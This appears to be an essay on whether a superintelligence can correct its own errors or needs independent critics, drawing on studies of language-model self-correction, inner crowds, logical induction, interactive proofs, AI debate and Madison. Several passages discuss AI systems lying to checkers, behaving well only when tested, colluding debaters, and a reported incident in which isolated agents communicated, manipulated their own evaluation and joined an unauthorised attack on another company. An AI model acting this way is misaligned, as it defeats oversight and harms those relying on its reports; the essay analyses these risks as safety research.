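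People can respond to news about their own judgement in the same two ways. Whichever way they revise their beliefs, they will not regard the resulting beliefs as mostly wrong. Egan and Elga proved limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is, and simple arithmetic gives one such limit. Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is at least 90 per cent confident of each answer. She expects at most 10 errors. If she gave a probability of *q* to making 50 or more errors, those cases would add at least 50*q* to the expected number, so *q* can be at most 10/50, or 20 per cent.

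The doctor can still be modest about her answers. She can expect ten of them to be wrong without knowing which ones, since she would change them if she knew. A colleague with different training might be able to identify some of the errors.

David Christensen argues that people should sometimes doubt conclusions they have reached correctly. In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he imagines a hospital resident who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. Even if his reasoning was flawless, he should become less confident, because he knows how often tired doctors make mistakes and cannot tell by examining his own reasoning whether he has made one. Christensen makes the same point about logic in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007). Someone who has correctly proved a theorem should be less than certain of it if she has reason to think she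 may have made a mistake. But coherence requires complete certainty about every logical truth, so she must either violate coherence or disregard her reason for doubt.

Christensen's argument makes Dawid's theorem less relevant to actual reasoners. No finite reasoner is fully coherent, since full coherence requires certainty about theorems that nobody has proved. A superintelligence could therefore doubt its own calibration, and a sensible one would. But the resident's doubt only gives him reason to lower his confidence. If tired residents get 70 per cent of such diagnoses right, he might lower it to 70 per cent, but he still would not know whether this diagnosis was wrong. He also would not need another person to raise the doubt, since he could have used a clock to work out how long he had been awake.

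### Cognitive ability and the bias blind spot

Most people see biases in others more readily than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that greater cognitive ability does not reduce it.

The researchers ran two studies, the first with 482 university students. Participants read descriptions of well-known biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. They rated themselves and other people separately on how prone they were to each bias, and the difference between the two ratings measured the blind spot. The researchers compared this difference with cognitive ability, including scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, and with habits such as open-minded thinking.

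Participants showed blind spots for many of the biases. If anything, more able participants had larger blind spots, though the correlations were small. This could be because more able people really are less biased than others and know it. To test this, West and colleagues also gave participants problems that tend to produce the biases. Participants without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases than those with one.

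In *Bias Blind Spot: Structure, Measurement, and Consequences* (2015), Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure the blind spot, which they found was distinct from intelligence. This supports the claim that ability does not help, but not the stronger suggestion that it makes matters worse. They also found that people with larger blind spots were more likely to ignore advice, so those who most need a critic may be the least likely to listen. In 2021, Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the original experiments by Pronin, Lin and Ross and again found that people saw less bias in themselves than in others. They also examined belief in free will, but not cognitive ability.

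The studies are good evidence against assuming that self-knowledge improves automatically with intelligence, but they cannot show what would happen far outside the human range. The range of ability among university students is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence. The ratings also measure what people think of themselves, which is only part of the ability to find one's own errors.

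Language models have shown a similar gap between describing a bias and avoiding it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could pick out a teenager's writing, then had them explain their mistakes. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

### The same mistake from two sources

Experimenters can put a mistake into a language model's own answer, which they cannot do with a person. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this to 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. In one condition, the model appeared to have just answered that 1 + 1 is 3, and Tsui let it continue. In the other, that statement appeared in the user's message. The question and the wording of the mistake were identical, so a model that corrected the user had the knowledge to correct itself.

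The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. The hardest set used mistakes that models had made in earlier solutions. The table shows the average share of problems the models answered correctly despite the mistake.

| Problems | Mistake in the user's message | Mistake in the model's own answer | Own answer followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
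| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the model's own mistake / accuracy with the user's mistake).

On school mathematics, the averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or about 79 per cent. Across all models and problems, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. This figure is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when a mistake appears to be its own, though people sometimes misread it as the share of its own errors that a model fails to correct. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models in the study, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

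Models rarely make errors like 1 + 1 = 3 on their own, so Tsui also examined mistakes that three small models had made themselves. When given their own uncorrected mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent, depending on the model and the test. They might have caught some of these on a second attempt even without the change in attribution. Tsui treats the figures as a minimum for the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, since a model may have missed the others for lack of knowledge or for some other reason.

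So the models missed roughly nine in ten of their natural mistakes, whether the mistakes were presented as their own or as someone else's. A fresh copy of the same model would presumably miss most of these too. Removing the blind spot would not solve the larger problem, that a model often cannot recognise the mistakes it tends to make.

### A defect that training can reduce

Simple remedies greatly reduce the blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's mistake reduced it by 89.3 per cent on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. The typical example in the data for ordinary chat models contains no phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the typical example in two large datasets for reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. On the school mathematics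 problems, it recovered from its own mistakes 36.3 per cent of the time, up from 1.9 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the training examples were about other subjects, so the model had learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

Models trained to reason at length have small blind spots or none, which counts against the view that the blind spot is a permanent feature of thinking alone. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, also attribute the blind spot to the labels that mark who is speaking. They moved a wrong claim from the model's own reasoning to a message from the user, a tool or the system's memory, without changing a character of it. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these moves significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, and the largest gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage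 points. They tested each combination on only 30 problems, which they chose because the model had previously let the mistake stand.

A general warning did much less. When told to check its reasoning, one model rejected its own wrong claim 16.7 per cent of the time. When told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it rejected the claim 3.3 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of the time when the claim appeared as a stored memory. As with the tired resident, vague self-doubt wasn't enough to locate the mistake. The model had often worked out the right answer anyway without mentioning the wrong one, and presenting the claim as a memory made no clear difference to the accuracy of its final answers. So part of this blind spot is a failure to report mistakes, which matters to anyone who relies on the written reasoning.

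Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They define a number ρ that measures whether a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or fades as the model writes. According to their theory, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word such as "Wait" overcomes it exactly when the word's effect is greater than

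(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The argument has serious problems. The proof first derives that the effect must be smaller than this threshold, then requires it to be larger. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with an effect should work. Petrova and Vejsiu explain the success of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, but under their theory there is no blind spot at that value. They also conclude that models need reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to learn self-correction, but Tsui removed most of the blind spot without it, by training on examples. The shortage of corrections in training data remains the better-supported explanation.

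Some forms of leniency are harder to correct. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate work they have just produced more favourably than the same work from elsewhere, and that more reasoning does not consistently reduce the difference. Even a model that has learned to look for a fault may not correct it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies noticing an error during reasoning as the main obstacle for four older open models, but these models solved fewer than 40 per cent of problems even when they had the error's location.

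### What the newest models gain from a second look

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a task close to real research. Engineers often compare computer designs in a simulator, which simplifies the real machine. The experimenters altered one calculation in such a simulator and asked each model which of four designs was best. The problems came in pairs with the same alteration and the same recommendation from the simulator, but the recommendation was correct in only one problem of each pair. A model therefore could not succeed by always trusting or always rejecting the simulator.

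GPT-6 Astra solved both problems of a pair in 79 of 87 attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, and every other model in fewer than half. When a model identified the simulator's fault, it still chose the wrong design about a quarter of the time.

The experimenters then asked each model to review its choice, without saying whether it was right. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong, a gain of 12 percentage points over 174 answers. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and got 15 newly wrong, so its score hardly changed. The two strongest models improved mainly by returning to correct recommendations they had rejected at first.

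These models could find some of their own errors, and the best ones needed little help. But the review also let them open files they had skipped and directed their attention to the simulator's faults, so Hwang and colleagues do not claim to have measured self-correction in general. They also did not compare the review with one by a different model, which is the comparison that matters most to a pluralist.

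Yin Li's *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) describes an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which stronger models make fewer errors but correct a smaller share of them. One plausible reason is that the easy errors disappear first. If that pattern continued, a superintelligence would make very few errors, but it could not find most of them by checking its own work.

### Which errors call for another reasoner

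Failed predictions reveal many errors. The reasoner who expected 60 per cent heads can count the tosses, and a doctor can see that her patient is getting worse. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that, within a single piece of reasoning, models usually recover after an open contradiction or a failed check. Without such a signal, the error tends to survive, although models trained to reason at length sometimes question a step unprompted. A superintelligence that kept honest records would need no critic for errors that show up quickly and do little harm. A critic is useful if the failure would come too late to help, as with a fifty-year treaty that collapsed into war.

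At the other extreme, nobody could expose the error. This would be true of Ann and Ben's well if no one could check the testing kit's wiring on water known to be clean. Adding more judges would not help anyone learn whether the well was safe. If all the judges assumed that the wiring was correct, their agreement would make the conclusion seem more reliable than it was.

Pluralism helps with errors that a reasoner cannot find but another reasoner can. These include the misread 7 and the hidden assumptions that Longino wanted critics to question. A mistaken ultimate goal might be another, if goals can be mistaken, because a reasoner that judged every proposal by its goal would never find a reason to reject that goal. A critic does not have to be more capable than the reasoner to find such errors, as long as it does not share them.

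The self-correction blind spot is weak evidence for this part of the pluralist case, because the model that misses the mistake can also catch it. Developers can train the model differently or have it review its work in a fresh session, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes. The natural mistakes that Tsui's models missed under either label are more relevant because a different reasoner might have caught them, but the experiment did not test this.

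A critic who has found a real error must still persuade the reasoner to take it seriously, and that depends on how reliable the reasoner thinks it is. Suppose a superintelligence is right 99 per cent of the time on some type of question but believes the figure is 99.99 per cent. Under Nitzan and Paroush's voting formula, it should defer to twelve independent dissenters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, but its inflated estimate would lead it to hold out against as many as 22. If someone could grade 1,000 of its answers, the grading would reveal about ten errors where the superintelligence expected none, and it could correct its estimate. On questions that nobody can grade, it could not make this correction and would keep overruling the twelve dissenters.

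## Whether one reasoner can play all the parts

A defender of the compensation reply can accept that a superintelligence would gain from rival opinions but argue that it could supply them itself. Internal pluralism means running several perspectives, models or critics inside a single reasoner, and a superintelligence could run millions, each far more capable than any human critic. It could also combine their forecasts by stacking instead of dropping the weaker models. On this version of the reply, people need separate parties only because one human mind can hold so few points of view.

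### A second guess and a second person

People can already do a little of this. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, immediately or three weeks later. The table gives the average squared error of the guesses, which Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues calculated from the original data for *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014).

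| Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| After three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |

Vul and Pashler found that people's second guesses were less accurate than their first, but that the average of the two was more accurate than either. They estimated that an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a delayed one about a third. In a preregistered replication with psychology students in Leuven, Steegen and colleagues also found that averaging helped, with or without the delay.

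In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) looked for a quicker way to make a person's second guess less dependent on the first. In their method, dialectical bootstrapping, people assume their first answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. The magazine *The Psychologist* reported that averaging the two answers improved accuracy by 4.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for people who just guessed twice. A critique, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, found that this difference disappeared under measures of accuracy that did not depend on how often people repeated their first answer, and concluded that the special instructions were unnecessary.

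Imagining somebody else's answer also helps, but less than asking somebody else. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, 93 of 150 participants in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another improved their estimates by averaging them with a guess made from another person's point of view. These averages were no better than averages of two different people's estimates.

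A simple model shows what the second person adds. Divide the average squared error of a guess into three parts: S, which everyone shares, B, which belongs to one person and stays the same each time she guesses, and N, which varies from guess to guess. If the personal parts are independent and cancel out across people, then

- error of one person's average over m guesses = S + B + N/m
- error of the average of m people guessing once each = S + (B + N)/m.

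If each part is 200, one guess has an error of 600. Two guesses by the same person reduce the error to 500, and one guess from each of two people reduces it to 400. One person would have to keep guessing forever to do as well as the two people.

Under the removal test, a superintelligence that made no slips would have an N of zero. It would gain nothing by guessing again, but a second reasoner could still reduce B. An equally able reasoner would halve it. If the second reasoner's personal error were 100 times as large, even the best weighted average would reduce the superintelligence's own B by only 1 per cent. On questions like these, another superintelligence would be a much better partner than a person.

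Internal critics would have to vary B as well as N. Delay seems to help people because they forget how they reached their first answer (Herzog and Hertwig 2014). A machine can get the same effect immediately by querying a fresh copy of itself, but the copy would probably retain most of B.

### Voices in a model's reasoning

Some language models seem to have developed a form of internal argument without anyone asking them to. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. They compared the models' written reasoning on 8,262 problems with that of ordinary chat models built from the same base models.

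They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the perspectives in each piece of reasoning. Gemini estimated how many voices it contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each one, described its expertise and assigned every word to a voice. It found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about how to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", including one that proposed new wordings and another that objected that "deep-seated" was not in the original. It found only one voice in the ordinary model's attempt.

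Kim, Lai and colleagues checked this method on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. Gemini assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. These results show that it can separate voices when several people are talking, but not that a single model's reasoning contains separate voices.

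The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions, and changed perspective, much more often than the ordinary models, even after allowing for the length of the text. To see whether this improved their answers, the researchers experimented on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They broke its internal activity into 32,768 features and chose one that is active on words like "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised. They strengthened or weakened that feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

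| Surprise feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the surprise feature made the model argue with itself more, but the model also checked its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle. The improvement could therefore have come from the extra checking rather than from any real difference of viewpoint. The feature resembles the word "Wait", which prompted the models in Tsui's experiments to correct themselves. Other conversational features, chosen at random, raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than random features unrelated to conversation. Weakening the surprise feature also reduced the model's performance only slightly, which is odd if internal debate contributed much to that performance.

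The training experiments are better evidence that dialogue is useful. Kim, Lai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and formatting. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent over 250 steps, and it began to question and contradict itself without being rewarded for it. In another experiment, they first gave each model worked solutions written as either a conversation or a monologue. After 40 steps of training, the Qwen model given conversations solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles, and the one given monologues solved 28 per cent. With a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. But the Qwen model that had seen neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the one given conversations.

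These results support internal pluralism as a way of searching for solutions. But the puzzles have answers that a model can check by simple arithmetic, and nobody compared the internal voices with a second model. A model's voices may contradict each other about sums and still all make the same assumption about a treaty.

### A market inside one reasoner

Theorists have also designed a reasoner whose opinions come entirely from internal competition. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove or refute. Their answer is a market in which a share in each statement pays £1 if the statement turns out to be true. The share's price is the reasoner's credence in the statement, so a price of 30p is a credence of 30 per cent.

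The traders are computer programs. Each day the reasoner does the following:

1. It adds another trader from a list of every trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly. A strategy reads past prices and states how much to buy or sell at each possible price today.
2. It scales down any bets that could lose more than the trader's budget.
3. It looks for prices at which the traders, taken together, could make almost no profit however the open questions turn out. If they want to buy more of a share than they want to sell, its price rises until they stop or it reaches £1. A theorem about fixed points guarantees that suitable prices exist, provided that the traders' orders change smoothly with the price.
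4. It adopts those prices as its credences, while a separate program goes on proving theorems and settling bets.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no trader on the list can make unlimited profits from this market while risking only a limited loss. Suppose each statement says that a certain digit of pi, too far along to calculate in time, is a 7. Suppose also that a tenth of these statements are true and that no quick method can tell which. If the shares stayed at 5p, a trader could keep buying one each time and gain 5p on average for ever, so the price has to settle near 10p. The same kind of argument shows that the reasoner learns many other patterns long before it can prove them.

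Logical induction is the best formal example of one reasoner playing all the parts. Its traders make conflicting bets and gain influence when they are right. The procedure eventually includes every trader on its list, so a strategy that looks foolish today will still be tested.

The traders make up for a limit on computation. A reasoner that saw every consequence of its axioms at once would price each theorem at £1 and have no use for traders. A real superintelligence might still have a use for such a market, but the published procedure is far too slow to run, and a practical version would have to leave out most of the traders. The market also relies on the theorem prover to settle its bets, and no program can quickly settle a bet on whether a treaty kept the peace for fifty years.

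### Many values in one mind

The traders disagree about facts. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an intelligent agent also needs several values that sometimes conflict. He calls value pluralism "an essential mechanism" of intelligence and denies that a superintelligence would eliminate it as an imperfection.

Heylighen's argument starts from the number of things an agent could consider. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a game of chess has around 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, and life has no fixed list of moves. An agent therefore has to know what is relevant before it starts to calculate. Animals manage this with many separate, evolved drives and senses. Hunger draws a deer towards food until the crack of a twig frightens it. The drives hold each other in check, so the animal rarely pursues any one of them to an extreme. Heylighen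 thinks language models absorb a similar mixture of values from human writing, and that an agent with one overriding goal would be paralysed by the number of possibilities.

Chess is a poor example for Heylighen's purpose. Chess programs have a single goal, and they win without examining every sequence of moves because they roughly estimate which positions are promising. So an agent can have one final goal and many rules of thumb. Heylighen is more convincing about goals that nobody can state completely, since an agent that weighs several imperfect measures is less likely to sacrifice everything to one of them.

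Even if Heylighen is right, his argument favours the compensation reply in its new form, because the deer's hunger and fear belong to the same deer. He does expect the most capable intelligence to come from people and machines working together, but his reason is that they gather data by acting in the world, which gives them better access to information.

### How varied one model's output is

Internal pluralism needs real variety, and a reasoner may produce much less of it than it could. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured the variety of answers from ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model 100 times to write about, quote or name a well-known member of one of six professions. In ten answers to the same request, the models typically produced between 1.9 and 4 different people. When asked for a famous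 physicist, they named only about 6 per cent of those on Wikipedia's list, and most often chose Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they gave Euclid's proof every time, though mathematicians have published at least 200 others.

None of these answers is wrong, and someone who asks for a well-known physicist may be happy with Einstein. But the results show that a model consulting itself repeatedly gets a narrow range of answers. Making its choice of words more random did little to widen that range.

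Asking a model for a different answer worked better. When Kirsten and colleagues listed the people a model had already named and told it to pick someone else, ten answers to a request included about two more different names on average. For some requests, 100 answers without this instruction had only about a hundredth of the variety of 100 answers with it. The models could therefore give answers that they seldom gave otherwise, and a superintelligence could learn to prompt itself for them. But about a fifth of the extra rounds produced no new valid name, and one small model named Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher.

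The study gives pluralists only limited support for consulting several models instead of one. Different models tended to name different people, so someone who used two would see more variety than someone who used one. But all ten together named only 2 to 24 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. Companies train their models on much of the same writing, so ten models can have much the same blind spots as one.

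### Who chooses the critics

A superintelligence with varied internal critics would still have to decide which critics to run, for how long, and what to do when they disagree. Suppose five critics examine a bad plan, and each has a 30 per cent chance of approving it. The chance that the plan goes ahead depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on whether their mistakes are independent.

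| The plan goes ahead if | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| at least one critic approves | 83% | 30% |
| a majority approves | 16% | 30% |
| all five approve | 0.2% | 30% |

If the critics have a common origin and all make the same mistakes, five are no better than one, whatever the rule. If their mistakes are independent, the rule matters a great deal, and a single reasoner that wants its plan approved may also be the one choosing the rule. If it stops consulting critics as soon as one agrees with it, it is using the first rule, perhaps without noticing.

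An internal critic exists only while the reasoner runs it, whereas an external critic can keep objecting after the reasoner stops listening and can take the objection to someone else. The reasoner could bind itself to a fair procedure, like the one used in the market for mathematical statements, but anyone who can rewrite the procedure can also remove the critic.

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from his own teachers. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found some support for this in a 2001 experiment, in which groups produced more good solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. That difference may be due to human psychology. A superintelligence could perhaps create a critic that sincerely held the opposing view, and it would be unlikely to take the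 critic less seriously just because it had asked the critic to object.

Internal critics also have the advantage of being able to inspect all of the reasoner's working, while an outsider usually sees only what the reasoner discloses. A good internal critic with full access might well be better at finding honest mistakes than an independent critic without it. The comparison changes if the reasoner might be dishonest.

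### Two suspects questioned apart

A detective who suspects two people of inventing an alibi puts them in separate rooms and asks about details, such as where they had dinner, what they ordered and who paid. They may have agreed on a story beforehand, but neither can hear the other's answers, so an invented detail is likely to give them away. A single suspect is harder to catch because he can fit each new answer to his earlier ones.

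Computer scientists have made this idea precise in the theory of interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that a statement is true. The checker's work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but it can toss coins to choose its questions. A good procedure lets an honest prover convince the checker of any true statement and gives a lying prover almost no chance of convincing it of a false one.

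A colour-blind checker illustrates how this is possible. A man tells her that two balls, which look the same to her, are different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks him whether she did. If the balls are different colours, he can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

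Adi Shamir proved in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) that a checker with one prover can verify the answers to exactly those problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. One example is working out who will win a game of Hex on a large board. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had proved in *Non-deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991) that with two provers who cannot communicate, the same checker can verify the answers to all problems in NEXP. These are problems where a "yes" has a written proof, but the proof may be exponentially long, so even for quite small problems it might fill more pages than the universe could hold. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

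To see why the second prover helps, suppose two provers claim they can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour.

1. The checker picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the regions on either side.
2. It picks one of those two regions at random and asks the second prover for its colour.
3. It accepts if the first prover gave two different colours and the second prover's answer agrees with the first's.

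The second prover hears only the name of one region, so its answers amount to a single fixed colouring of the map. If the claim is false, that colouring must give the same colour to both sides of some border. When the checker picks that border, the first prover must either give both regions the same colour, which exposes the lie at once, or disagree with the second prover about at least one of them. In that case, the checker asks the second prover about a region where they disagree at least half the time. On a map with 100 borders, the checker therefore catches the provers at least once in 200 rounds on average, and their chance of escaping detection for 2,000 rounds is less than 1 in 20,000.

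A single prover could pass the check every time without committing to a colouring of the whole map. It would invent different colours for the two countries on either side of whichever border the checker picked, then repeat one of those colours when asked the second question.

With 100 borders, the checker could ask to see the finished map. The method becomes useful when a short program describes a map with more regions than anyone could list. Random checks would almost never hit the bad border, so Babai, Fortnow and Lund had the provers encode their claim as a polynomial, which makes an error show up at almost every point. Two different polynomials in one variable, with no power above 100, can agree at no more than 100 points. If the checker picks one of a million points at random, it will notice a difference at least 99.99 per cent of the time.

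Here the removal test clearly counts against the compensation reply. The provers have no cognitive limits, yet separating them still lets the checker verify more. The gain comes from the checker's limits and the risk that the provers will lie, and it goes to the checker, since the provers learn nothing from each other. A superintelligent ruler could therefore be right that it has no use for a second superintelligence, even though one would be very useful to the people it rules.

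The theorem requires that neither prover learn the other's questions, but it doesn't require the two provers to differ. They can be exact copies, and they can plan their lies together before the questions start. The formal result therefore doesn't support the idea that different viewpoints are valuable. A third prover also adds nothing that two cannot do. Having two voices inside one mind can't guarantee the necessary separation. Running two copies on separate machines could, but somebody other than the copies has to keep the machines apart.

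That may be hard. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg 2026) describes an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 joined an unauthorised attack on the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

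In another approach, the provers hear each other but have opposing goals. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AI systems should argue before a human judge. A judge who can only check a short proof can handle the class of problems called NP. If the debaters play perfectly, the same judge can correctly judge every problem in the class PSPACE, because each debater will point to the step where the other went wrong. This depends on the debaters trying to beat each other. Two systems that preferred to cooperate could agree not to mention the flaw.

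All these results apply to questions with a precise mathematical form. Nobody knows how to write "Will this treaty keep the peace?" as a map-colouring problem. A superintelligence might have to reduce it to smaller claims that people could test, and those people would have to judge for themselves whether the reduction was fair.

### Madison's departments

Politicians understood the risk of dishonesty long before computer scientists did. In *Federalist No. 10* (1787), James Madison wrote that no man may be a judge in his own cause, because his interest would bias his judgement and perhaps corrupt his integrity. He also wrote that people would form different opinions as long as their reason remained fallible. But his defence of the separation of powers in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) relied mainly on motive. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and proposed giving the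 members of each branch of government the means and the personal reasons to resist the others.

Madison divided one government into departments, somewhat as internal pluralism divides one reasoner, but he wanted the departments to be independent of each other. The members of each should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. A superintelligence's internal critics would meet neither condition, since it would create them and supply the computing power they run on. Making the critics cleverer would not help, because they would still depend on the superintelligence.

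Törnberg applies similar reasoning to AI agents that carry out and review scientific research. He recommends choosing reviewers run by different people or organisations and, where possible, drawn from different model families. Having separate operators makes it harder for one authority to appoint and dismiss all the critics. Mixing model families reduces the mistakes that come from a common origin, though the results on famous physicists suggest that some will remain. He also wants reviewers to record their judgements before they see anyone else's, just as the detective's suspects must answer before they can compare notes.

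One of these measures can succeed while another fails. Two rival companies might rent the same model, so they would make the same mistakes even though their motives were independent. A single company might run models from five developers but suppress any report it disliked. Törnberg presents his principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them by giving matched groups of agents different rules. He has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, to try some of them, but has not yet reported whether following them catches more errors.

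### If the ruler means well

Madison admitted that his argument depended on doubts about the rulers. If angels governed, he wrote, "neither external nor internal controls on government would be necessary". Suppose, then, that a superintelligence is honest and wants what is best for the people it rules.

If people know that a prover is honest and never makes mistakes, they can ask it for the answer and don't need a second prover. Most of the case for having different operators also disappears, because no critic would risk being silenced for a bad reason. The compensation reply succeeds to this extent, but it relies on an assumption about the ruler's motives that greater intelligence doesn't justify.

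Madison's remark doesn't cover angels who are mistaken. A ruler with excellent intentions can still lack a fact that only the café manager knows, or its hypothesis class can leave out uncomfortable chairs. It might silence a critic in good faith because it was sure the critic was wrong. Good intentions would give it a reason to look for such errors, and it could use internal critics to find many of them. If all its internal critics shared an error, separate parties that did not share it would still help.

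A ruler can also mean well without people knowing that it does. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident that a superintelligence is honest. A dishonest one would have reason to behave well during tests. If it would pass each test as reliably as an honest one, then by Bayes' rule their confidence would still be 95 per cent after a thousand passes. But suppose they find a test, perhaps one that involves questioning two separated copies, that an honest system always passes and a dishonest one fails half the time. Each independent pass doubles the odds that the system is honest, so ten passes raise them from 19 to 1 to more than 19,000 to 1.

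An honest superintelligence would have a reason to accept outside checks even if it learned nothing from them, because they would give people good grounds for trusting it. Simulating its own critics would not provide the same evidence, since a dishonest system could stage an equally convincing debate.
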